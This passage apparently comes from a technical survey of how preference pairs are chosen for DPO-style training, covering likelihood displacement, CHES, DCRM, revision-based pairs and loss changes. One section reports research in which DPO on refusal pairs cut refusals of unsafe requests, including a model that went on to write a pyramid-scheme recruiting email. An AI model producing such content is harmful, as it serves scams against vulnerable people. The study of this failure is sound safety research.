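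The experiments used DPO to train Mistral 7B on the selected pairs, then measured its win rate against the model before DPO, with a reward model as the judge. Training on random pairs gave a win rate of 57–58%. With λ at zero, the method picked two typical responses regardless of how similar they were, and the win rate was 55.3%. With λ at 0.5, the method also favored dissimilar responses, and the win rate rose to 60.3%. A second judge showed smaller differences in the same direction.

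This is probably better evidence for dissimilar pairs than REAL's win rates, and it doesn't depend on human labelling errors, because a reward model supplied the labels. But it doesn't support simply choosing the least similar pair. Jinnai and Honda's method selects two responses that differ from each other but are each typical of what the model writes, much as REAL's centroid method does when there are many responses to choose from.

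## The case for removing pairs the model represents alike

Training on a pair of similar responses can do harm even if the pair is labeled correctly. Razin and colleagues argue that such pairs are dangerous less because their learning signal is weak than because it is misdirected, lowering the probability of the chosen response and raising that of some response outside the pair. They also argue that the similarity responsible is in how the model being trained represents the two responses, which a comparison of the texts may miss.

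### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment uses one-token answers. Each prompt gives the model a statement and asks whether the model would say it. They briefly fine-tuned three models on one-word answers, then trained each with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The table shows how far the probability of the chosen word fell, averaged over runs on several prompts.

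| Model | Chosen and rejected | Largest fall | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

These are the largest falls between any two steps of training, and some of them were temporary. In Gemma 2B, "No" ended training about 0.84 more probable than it started. In OLMo 1B the fall lasted, but the words that replaced "No" changed. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no" with a leading space.

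Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The move from "No" to "no" is benign, and the early rise of "Yes" is catastrophic. Ordinary training uses each pair only once or a few times, so the early stage may be more relevant.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" gain on both because of how a language model scores the next word. The model represents the text so far as a hidden vector, and each word's score is the dot product of that vector with a vector for the word. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, running from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. "No" minus "Never" is 0.5, so DPO raises the hidden value. If it rises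 by 0.5, the score of "Never" changes by −0.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both.

Real training also adjusts the word vectors, which pushes up the probability of "No". Real vectors also have many dimensions. In Gemma 2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Most of the push on the hidden vector is therefore in a direction unrelated to "No".

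### How the CHES score works

For longer responses, the hidden vectors of the two responses matter as well. Each token in a response has a hidden vector, which the model computes from the prompt and the tokens before it. Let S₊ be the sum of these vectors for the chosen response and S₋ the sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity is

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − |S₊|².

A higher score means that the model represents the responses as more alike, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Hidden vectors are cheaper to get, because the model only has to read each response once. If S₊ is (3, 1), then |S₊|² is 10, and three possible rejected responses give these scores:

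| Rejected response | S₋ | S₊ · S₋ | CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | (2.8, 1.2) | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| Dissimilar | (0.5, 2.5) | 4 | −6 |
| Similar and twice as long | (5.6, 2.4) | 19.2 | 9.2 |

The last response points in the same direction as the first, but its score is much higher because S₋ is a sum over twice as many tokens. In real data too, such as UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors are positive, so nearly every extra token in the rejected response raises the score.

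Razin and colleagues therefore also define a length-normalized score, which replaces the sums with averages. If the chosen response has two tokens, its average vector is (1.5, 0.5). The similar response averages (1.4, 0.6) whether it has two tokens or four, so its normalized score is −0.1 at either length. The dissimilar response, also with two tokens, scores −1.5.

REAL's cosine similarity also compares hidden vectors, but it ignores their magnitudes. Two pairs with the same cosine can therefore have different CHES scores, even after CHES is normalized for response length. CHES also isn't symmetric, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses can change the score.

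### Ranking pairs by how much displacement they cause

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, a dataset that includes human preferences. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. For each of the same three models as before, they trained a separate copy on each subset with DPO and measured the average change in the log-probability of that subset's chosen responses.

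Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher CHES scores, without exception, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets.

Two other measures, length-normalized edit distance and the dot product of the two responses' final hidden vectors, failed the same test. With either measure, chosen responses gained probability at almost every level of similarity, and the few losses were small. Razin and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues (2024) had linked displacement to small edit distances in controlled settings. The link didn't hold in these more varied datasets, so similar wording is a poor guide to which pairs cause displacement.

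However, the test used the score without length normalization, so it may partly have sorted the pairs by length. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma 2B is two tutorials on braiding hair, with 268 tokens in the chosen response and 564 in the rejected one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama 3 8B has a 508-token recipe for crab bisque as the chosen response and a 16-token rejected response with no recipe. Ranking the pairs by length difference might have predicted displacement nearly as well, but the test didn't include that comparison. The braiding tutorials are also worded quite differently, so a pair with a high CHES score isn't necessarily a near-duplicate.

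### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for practical harm by training models to refuse unsafe requests. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each generate two answers per prompt. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. They always marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind.

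Both models already refused most of the prompts, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of them. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama refused twice in almost the same words, and the reward model scored one refusal higher, but after DPO Llama wrote the email.

On the training prompts, DPO cut Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both responses were refusals. This is the strongest evidence for their view, because wrong labels can't explain the drop when the chosen response is a refusal either way.

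The researchers tried three remedies. The first added a supervised loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The second replaced the original pairs with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal. A range of models wrote these responses, and people labelled them. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses.

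| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| With a supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Didn't fall |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Didn't fall |
| Lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised loss |

After filtering, the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability, but the models refused more often, presumably because the probability went to other refusals. Adding the supervised loss stopped this displacement but increased refusals less than filtering did. A fall in the chosen response's probability therefore doesn't by itself show that training has gone wrong.

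The training set contained 85% of the 435 prompts, so the filtered dataset, the lowest-scoring 5%, had only about 18 pairs. One pass through them in batches of 32 is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. Too little training can't explain why refusals rose, but a comparison with 18 random pairs would have shown how much of the improvement was due to CHES. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55, gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

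The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, because these tended to have higher normalized scores than mixed pairs. A developer who already has the judge's labels could keep only the mixed pairs. CHES would be more useful for tasks where responses don't fall into such clear categories, but its benefits are also least certain there.

### What the filter costs

Removing 95% of the data is hard to justify if displacement is usually harmless. Razin and colleagues accept that it often is, since DPO regularly improves models at following general instructions, and they leave open whether CHES filtering would help there. Filtering is more likely to help in mathematics, where only a few responses to a problem are correct, so almost any displacement moves probability to wrong answers.

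The theory behind the score already simplifies by treating hidden vectors as free parameters, and CHES simplifies it further. In the full formula, each dot product between hidden vectors has a coefficient, which depends on the tokens that come next and the probabilities the model assigns them. CHES sets all of these coefficients to 1. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of them were positive on average, so the simplification is reasonable for long responses, but in some short responses the omitted coefficients are what matters.

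The sentences that name Canberra and Sydney as Australia's capital differ only in the last word. If each word is one token, S₊ and S₋ are equal, because the hidden vector for each word depends only on the text before it. The CHES score is therefore 0, the same as for two copies of one sentence. (Counting the end-of-response marker would add one vector that reflects the city's name.) Every pair of one-token responses also scores 0, including "No" and "Never". The displacement in that experiment came from the word vectors, which CHES leaves out.

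A filter that kept only the lowest-scoring 5% would almost certainly discard the Canberra pair, although its label is clear and its responses differ on exactly what the question asks. CHES is meant to measure the risk of displacement, not how much a model could learn from a pair, so a developer who filters by it may lose some of the most instructive examples.

The score also measures each pair separately. *Unintentional Unalignment* already allows for effects between pairs, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes them in training. The latter finds that updates from one pair changed the probabilities of responses with related meanings in other pairs, and suggests this as a further cause of displacement. Removing high-scoring pairs wouldn't necessarily prevent this effect.

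### Changing the loss instead of the data

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, accept that similar responses cause displacement but keep all the pairs. They multiply the implicit reward of the rejected response by a number f, slightly below 1:

loss = −log σ(reward(chosen) − f × reward(rejected)).

In ordinary DPO, the loss doesn't change if both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. With f = 0.95 and β = 0.1, a fall of 100 in both reduces the margin inside σ by 0.5, so the loss rises. The penalty is small, but it applies throughout training and discourages updates that make both responses less likely.

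Compared with DPO, one step on a pair changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) × g₊·g₋, where g₊ and g₋ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. This helps the chosen response whenever the gradients point in broadly the same direction, which Yang and colleagues found for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. The chosen log-probability can still fall, however. With g₊ = (1, 0) and g₋ = (1.5, 0.2), DPO changes it by −0.5, and setting f to 0.95 only improves this to −0.425. A much smaller f would make the change positive, but it would also weaken the contrast between the two responses.

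The change also affects pairs that have no effect in DPO. In one UltraFeedback example that Yang and colleagues quote, the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." With f below 1, training still slightly raises the probability of "Female." whether or not that is the right answer.

The chosen responses did become more probable. Llama 3 8B's perplexity on chosen responses from UltraFeedback's test set (lower means the model predicts the text better) was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with f at 0.95. Answer quality changed much less. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored conversations out of 10, Llama 3 8B got 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f at 0.9 and 6.44 with f at 0.95. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed value of f beat DPO, although gradually raising f from 0.95 to 1 increased the score from 6.88 to 7.04.

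Yang and colleagues also report that their models beat DPO in direct comparisons when f was close to 1. But the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each response was to it, which favours a method designed to make chosen responses more probable.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) attribute displacement to the loss rather than to similarity. DPO compares only the two responses in a pair, so nothing in it preserves their combined probability. Suppose a model gives the rejected response a probability of 0.4, the chosen one 0.3 and a third response 0.3. Training could make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one by lowering the rejected response to 0.1 and the chosen one to 0.2, which would leave 0.7 for the third response, which no rater has seen.

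Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ (log [total probability now / total probability under the reference model])².

Both totals cover only the two responses in the pair, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the total falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so the penalty is 0.72λ. If the probability of the rejected response moved to 0.2 and that of the chosen one to 0.5, the total would stay at 0.7 and the penalty would be zero. For real responses, the method uses an average probability per token, because the probability of a long response is close to zero.

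Im and colleagues also examined which tokens lost probability when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO. The log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the token that lost the most in each response typically lost about 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less probable. A few such tokens can sharply reduce the probability of a whole response while the rest of it remains nearly as likely as before. This helps explain why DPO can improve a model's answers even as the chosen responses become less probable.

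With the penalty and length normalization, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.7% to 25.0%, a relative gain of 15%, although the paper puts it at over 20%. Its average on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 3.0 points above the starting model's, while ordinary DPO had lowered that average by 3.3 points. Adding a supervised loss instead, which was the second-best remedy for refusals, cut the win rate to 4.1%, compared with 18.8% for the starting model.

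Im and colleagues argue that earlier explanations don't cover both DPO and methods that use no reference model, such as SimPO. But *Unintentional Unalignment* extends its theory to SimPO, and the two explanations are compatible. The loss may let probability move from any pair to other responses, and more may move when the model represents the pair alike. Measuring how much the penalty helps at each level of CHES would test this.

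Other researchers have changed different parts of the objective. *ACPO* (2026) uses asymmetric constraints to counter displacement in models that handle both images and text. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model.

### The same effect in reinforcement learning

Displacement also occurs without preference pairs. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model answers the same question several times, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had small models answer each maths problem eight times. After a single update, some correct answers had barely gained probability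 and others had lost it.

The gains were smallest when the wrong answers were partly right or reached the right result in the wrong format. Training only on the correct answers raised their probability much more, but average performance on maths benchmarks was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO, so the wrong answers were evidently useful despite their side effects. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also argues for keeping them and assessing the influence of individual tokens.

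The consequences can be more severe when a model uses a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that correct responses from Qwen 2.5 models became steadily less probable while the reward was still rising. After about 120 steps in one run, their probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so GRPO was penalizing good searches because the answers that followed were wrong.

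The remedy penalizes any fall in the probability of a search or answer within responses that scored at least average, and only on the tokens responsible for the fall. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35%, measured at the best checkpoint before the collapse, to 48%.

A filter applied before training couldn't have done this, because GRPO generates new responses during training. The hidden vectors of correct and incorrect responses also became more alike as training went on, so CHES scores from the starting model may gradually become outdated even for a fixed dataset.

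## The case for pairs that differ only where it matters

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues consider high similarity desirable. In preference training, a model can learn any difference between the chosen and rejected responses that lowers the loss, so they argue that a pair should differ in what makes one response better and in little else. Filtering out pairs with high cosine similarity or high CHES scores would probably discard many of the pairs they consider ideal.

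### Learning the wrong difference

In a pilot experiment, Huang and Goyal built pairs in which the chosen response always came from Gemma 2 9B and the rejected one from Mistral 7B, a weaker model. After DPO on these pairs, Llama 2 7B won 9.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, down from 10.4%, and used more emojis. Huang and Goyal count five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most as emojis, although at least one of those five is the code for a line break. Most of the other tokens produce bold text and bullet points. Gemma's responses contained more of these tokens than Mistral's, so Llama had learned a real but unhelpful difference between the two sets of responses.

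A pilot on school maths problems failed in a similar way. People wrote the chosen solutions, and Llama 2, the model being trained, wrote the rejected ones. Training lowered its accuracy from 23.9% to 18.2%. Digits were more common in the human solutions, and the model began to repeat meaningless calculations full of them.

Huang and Goyal also had a reward model label the Gemma and Mistral pairs, and it preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time. With these labels, Llama 2's win rate rose to 11.5%. The texts hadn't changed, so their similarity can't explain the improvement. Gemma's style no longer always matched the chosen label, and the new labels were presumably more accurate.

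*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested irrelevant differences under more controlled conditions. In its example, the prompt is to write a story ending with "The devil is in the details". If the chosen response is *Hansel and Gretel* with that ending and the rejected one is *Little Red Riding Hood* without it, the label doesn't show that the choice of fairy tale was irrelevant.

In one experiment, a model had to write a letter a certain number of times, in capitals or lowercase. The rejected response was always wrong and in lowercase. When the correct response was in capitals, the model quickly learned to write capitals but improved less at the task than when both responses were in lowercase. In the other experiment, the model had to write a story with a given first and last sentence, and the rejected story lacked one of them. Training worked well when both responses told the same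 story. When they told different stories, training made the model worse, even though the choice of story probably had no consistent connection with which response was preferred.

The full SPaR method applies this to ordinary instructions. A model answers, and a copy of it trained as a "refiner" finds answers that break an instruction. The refiner then searches through possible corrections until one passes. The failed answer and its correction become a DPO pair. After three rounds, Llama 3 8B followed every instruction in 78.0% of the prompts in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, compared with 75.4% without refinement.

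The refined pairs had an average string similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for independently sampled answers. This small gap suggests that the content of the differences matters more than their size. The corrections didn't always succeed. In a test, the final refiner approved 90.5% of its own corrections, while GPT-4o approved 79.0%.

### Revising an answer with a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their revision method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). GPT-4 Turbo revises an answer from the model to be trained, and the revision becomes the chosen response. They instruct GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who improves a student's work with minimal changes.

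The chosen responses therefore come from a stronger model, which could itself be an advantage. The dataset in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch helps separate this possible advantage from the effect of revision. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of their four datasets. Their filtering left about 29,000 of the 32,000 pairs in every dataset except the on-policy one.

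They also designed a new loss, because DPO controls only the gap between the two implicit rewards and can lower both. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) sets a direction for each reward separately. The version called APO-zero is meant to raise the chosen reward above zero and push the rejected one below it:

loss = −σ(reward(chosen)) + σ(reward(rejected)).

When training starts, both rewards are zero and the APO-zero gradient points in the same direction as the DPO gradient. The two losses diverge later because APO-zero scales each response's gradient by σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), where r is that response's own reward. This factor is 0.25 when the reward is zero and shrinks as the reward moves away from zero.

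Suppose the chosen reward has fallen to −0.5 and the rejected reward to −3. DPO then pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the same strength, 0.076. APO-zero pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 0.235 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.045, a ratio of about five to one. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.2), a ratio of just over 1.5 was enough for the chosen response to gain probability.

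Another version, APO-down, lowers both rewards and lowers the rejected one more. It suits datasets whose chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes. For example, about 80% of the chosen responses in the off-policy dataset came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B, so making them more probable could harm the model.

### How the revised pairs performed

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues relied mainly on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the change in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints, giving the June result first. Supervised fine-tuning used only the chosen responses.

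| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 | +0.95 / +2.70 |
| On-policy, judged | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 | +0.65 / +4.20 |
| Off-policy, judged | +1.10 / +4.30 | +0.80 / +4.65 | −1.95 / +2.85 |
| Stronger model preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | +2.45 / +5.05 |

Training Llama on the revised pairs with APO-zero gave the largest gain on both versions. On the June version, the gain closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. The revised answers helped much less when Llama was trained only to imitate them, so their quality alone doesn't explain the result.

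Training Llama to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers improved its scores, but training it to prefer those answers to its own lowered the scores under both DPO and APO-zero. The answers were evidently useful, and the harm came from contrasting them with Llama's. With DPO, the revised pairs did better than the unrevised ones by 5.6 points in June and 8.2 in August.

The evidence for revised pairs over ordinary on-policy pairs is much weaker. Under DPO, revised pairs trailed on-policy pairs by 3.5 points on the June score and were about level on the August score. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and then more like APO-down, which lowers the chosen reward. Lowering that reward is a poor fit for revised answers, which are generally better than the model's own. APO-down lowered the June score by 1.05 points at its best checkpoint and by 5.22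 on average. Close pairs may therefore need a loss that keeps the chosen response's reward from falling.

The gain of 7.65 points also overstates the method's benefit, because it comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the same test. Across all 18 checkpoints, training on the revised pairs with APO-zero raised the score by an average of 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August. The best averages for any other dataset were 1.60 and 3.52, so the revised pairs still lead, but by only about one point.

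The gain was uneven across subjects as well. More than half of it came from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The 29,000 revisions are unlikely to have taught Llama so many new facts, so training may partly have changed how it presents the facts it already knew.

On-policy pairs did better on AlpacaEval, where their best gain in length-adjusted win rate was 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for the revised pairs. Under DPO, the gains were 4.98 and 2.65 points, respectively. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this benchmark less because a language model judges the answers without a reference. They also doubt its length adjustment for models that almost always write longer answers than the baseline. But the best on-policy model lengthened its answers by 386 characters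 and the best revised-pair model by 520, so a bias toward long answers is unlikely to explain the on-policy lead.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the revised pairs more strongly than these benchmarks do. The APO-zero loss is a sum of two separate terms, so it also works on single responses labelled good or bad. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split the revised pairs into single responses, the best gain fell from 7.65 to 1.40 points in June and from 5.95 to 3.20 in August. Splitting the on-policy pairs changed the best gain little, from 4.65 to 4.35 in June and from 5.35 to 5.60 in August.

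One explanation is that shared words cancel only if both responses contribute to the same update. A revision copies whole passages in order, so more cancels than with two separate answers that use similar vocabulary. But splitting may also have changed the number of updates, so the result is only suggestive.

### Dividing the quality gap by the distance

A smaller revision has fewer irrelevant differences but usually adds less quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest testing revisions of increasing intensity to find the best level. Huang and Goyal combine the two sides in a single number, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

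DCRM = (σ(reward margin) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability gap + 1).

The numerator stands for the differences a developer wants the model to learn, and the denominator for all the differences. The margin comes from a reward model called ArmoRM, whose scores lie close together, so a typical margin is only a few hundredths. The table compares two invented pairs. Its DCRM values are multiplied by 1,000, as in Huang and Goyal's results.

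| Pair | Reward margin | Edit distance | Log-probability gap | DCRM × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer | 0.04 | 300 | 50 | 0.028 |
| Two separate answers | 0.06 | 550 | 250 | 0.019 |

The separate answers have a larger quality gap, but the revised pair has a DCRM about 1.5 times as high because its differences are more concentrated. The formula is much less reliable for near-duplicates. If two responses differ by one token, with a log-probability gap of 2 and a reward margin of 0.001, their DCRM is 0.063, more than double the revised pair's. A margin that small could easily be an error in the reward model, as it might be for the brainstorming pair with "into" and "to".

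Adding the two distances is also somewhat arbitrary, since one counts tokens and the other is a difference in log-probability. In pairs of Llama 2's own responses, the average edit distance is about 13 times the average log-probability difference, so the log-probability difference has little effect on the sum.

### Does a higher DCRM lead to better training?

Huang and Goyal trained models with DPO on datasets that varied in DCRM and measured the change in their length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates. That change had a correlation of 0.59 with DCRM, −0.51 with edit distance, −0.55 with the log-probability gap and 0.43 with the reward margin. DCRM accounts for about 35% of the variation, and the log-probability gap alone accounts for almost as much. DCRM's correlation with improvement was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, possibly because MT-Bench tests longer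 conversations than those in the training data.

These correlations don't isolate the effect of similarity, because the datasets also differ in where the responses came from. Pairs of Llama 2's own responses had a higher DCRM than pairs from other models and produced the highest win rate, but that advantage could come from training on-policy. Llama 3.2 1B went against the general pattern, reaching a win rate of 22.8% with its own pairs (DCRM 0.075) and 27.8% with pairs from Llama 3 8B (about half that DCRM).

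A better test keeps the source of the responses fixed and changes only how the pairs are chosen. Huang and Goyal picked the pair with the highest DCRM from the same responses, instead of the pair with the largest reward margin. They call this best-of-N² pairing, because N responses from each of two models can form N² pairs. The table shows the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates.

| Model trained | Source of the responses | Largest margin | Highest DCRM |
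|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 2B | Itself | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 23.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 24.4% | 26.1% |

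Choosing pairs by DCRM never did worse and gained 1.8 points on average. For Llama 3.2's own responses, it lowered the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and the average reward margin from 0.042 to 0.036, so accepting a slightly smaller quality gap to get closer responses was worthwhile. This is much better evidence than the correlations, although the gains are modest and results on the other benchmarks are less consistent. For instance, Llama 2's Arena-Hard score fell slightly with its own responses.

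Selecting pairs by closeness alone helped little. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward margin from the formula and selected the closest pairs, Llama 2's win rate was 14.8%, compared with 12.6% before training. When they removed edit distance instead, the win rate rose to 24.0% but the Arena-Hard score fell, so it isn't clear that both distances are needed.

The benefit also levelled off once a dataset's average DCRM passed about 0.075. Huang and Goyal suspect that the reward model is the limiting factor, which is plausible because DCRM's numerator depends entirely on it. If the reward model is biased towards a stylistic habit, that habit will count as a desired difference, and a small edit distance will then raise the pair's DCRM further.

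Carefully edited texts can reveal such biases. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies the pattern "not X, but Y" in language models' Mandarin answers. It compares each original sentence with one version that reverses the order and another that keeps only Y. Several evaluators favoured the original even where the correction was unnecessary, though ArmoRM's preference was weaker.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) objects more broadly to selecting data by outside scores, arguing that the value of a pair also depends on the model, the training settings and the loss. DCRM accounts for the model through the log-probability gap, but it doesn't account for the loss, and the choice of loss made a seven-point difference for the revised pairs on the June test.

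Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs and count those in which the chosen response was better on a relevant quality, such as correctness. In pairs of Llama 2's own responses, 42% of the differences met this standard, compared with 36% when the chosen response always came from Gemma. The gap was wider for the changes in Llama 2's answers after training, where 30% met the standard when it trained on its own pairs and 19% when it trained on the others. Even in the better dataset, most of the differences weren't ones a developer would particularly want to teach.

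### Edited pairs for reward models

Editing can also introduce irrelevant differences. A clearer answer may be longer, so a reward model trained on edits for clarity could learn to reward length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The original and the rewrite form a pair with a clear label.

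Crome then shows some of the same answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so whatever still separates them, including length, shouldn't affect the score. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest when d is zero, so training pulls the scores together.

Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5% with Gemma 2 9B and the standard Bradley–Terry loss. RRM, an earlier method of adding artificial pairs, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety and reasoning. On the harder chat questions, Crome beat RRM in only three of six comparisons across models and training methods.

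Edited pairs without ties did worse than every version that included ties. Srivastava and colleagues kept an artificial pair only if an ordinary reward model ranked it wrongly or with low confidence, so some of the improvement may come from selecting difficult examples.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used edited pairs to measure biases and then reduce them. GPT-4o rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while leaving the rest alone. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Because any rewriting leaves traces, GPT-4o then rewrote the biased answer to remove the bias, and the study compared the two rewrites. Reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the majority of human raters on about 40% of such pairs.

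To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither response had a given fault and added the fault to the rejected response. This usually makes the two responses less alike, whereas CLAIR makes them more alike, but the added difference is always a reason to prefer the chosen response. The reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its overall RewardBench accuracy hardly changed.

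Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so training them against both was an overcorrection. Edited pairs isolate a difference well, but whoever makes them still has to know which version people prefer.

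### Pairs built for particular tasks

Narrow pairs are easiest to build when the task has a fixed format. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) extracts information from what patients write and creates wrong outputs by swapping a label for one the model often confuses with it, deleting an entry or inserting a false one. The rest of the output stays the same. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) applies the idea to images by regenerating only the most noticeable regions of a real photograph.

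Two solutions to a reasoning problem can differ in strategy and in how well they carry it out. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates these differences by first pairing the best strategy for a problem with the alternatives, then pairing better and worse attempts at the same strategy. The later pairs are meant to hold the strategy constant, so their responses needn't share much wording.

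Developers can also remove a misleading difference by changing the prompt. Suppose a prompt requires fewer than 100 words and no bullet points. One response is short but has bullet points, and the other is long but has none. Whichever response is chosen, the pair teaches the model to break one of the instructions. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) solves this by reversing the instruction that the chosen response breaks. If the short response is chosen, the new prompt requires bullet points, so the short response follows both instructions and the long one follows neither.

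Both responses keep their original wording, so no measure of textual similarity would detect the improvement. But the method needs instructions with a clear opposite, and it can't remove differences that no instruction mentions, such as the two responses using different fairy tales.

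## The case for keeping every pair and reweighting shared tokens

A filter that removes similar pairs keeps or discards each pair whole, but the tokens within a pair can differ greatly in importance. The Canberra and Sydney sentences share five words that carry no preference and differ in one word, which determines which sentence is preferred. Filtering by CHES score would almost certainly discard this pair. Some researchers therefore keep every pair and change how much each token counts.

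In ordinary DPO, a response's implicit reward is β times a sum over its tokens, and every token has the same weight. Token-weighted methods use

reward = β Σ w_t [log π(token t) − log π_ref(token t)],

where w_t is the weight of token t and each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If every weight is 1, this is DPO. A weight of 0 removes a token from the score but leaves it in the text, so the model still uses it to predict later tokens.

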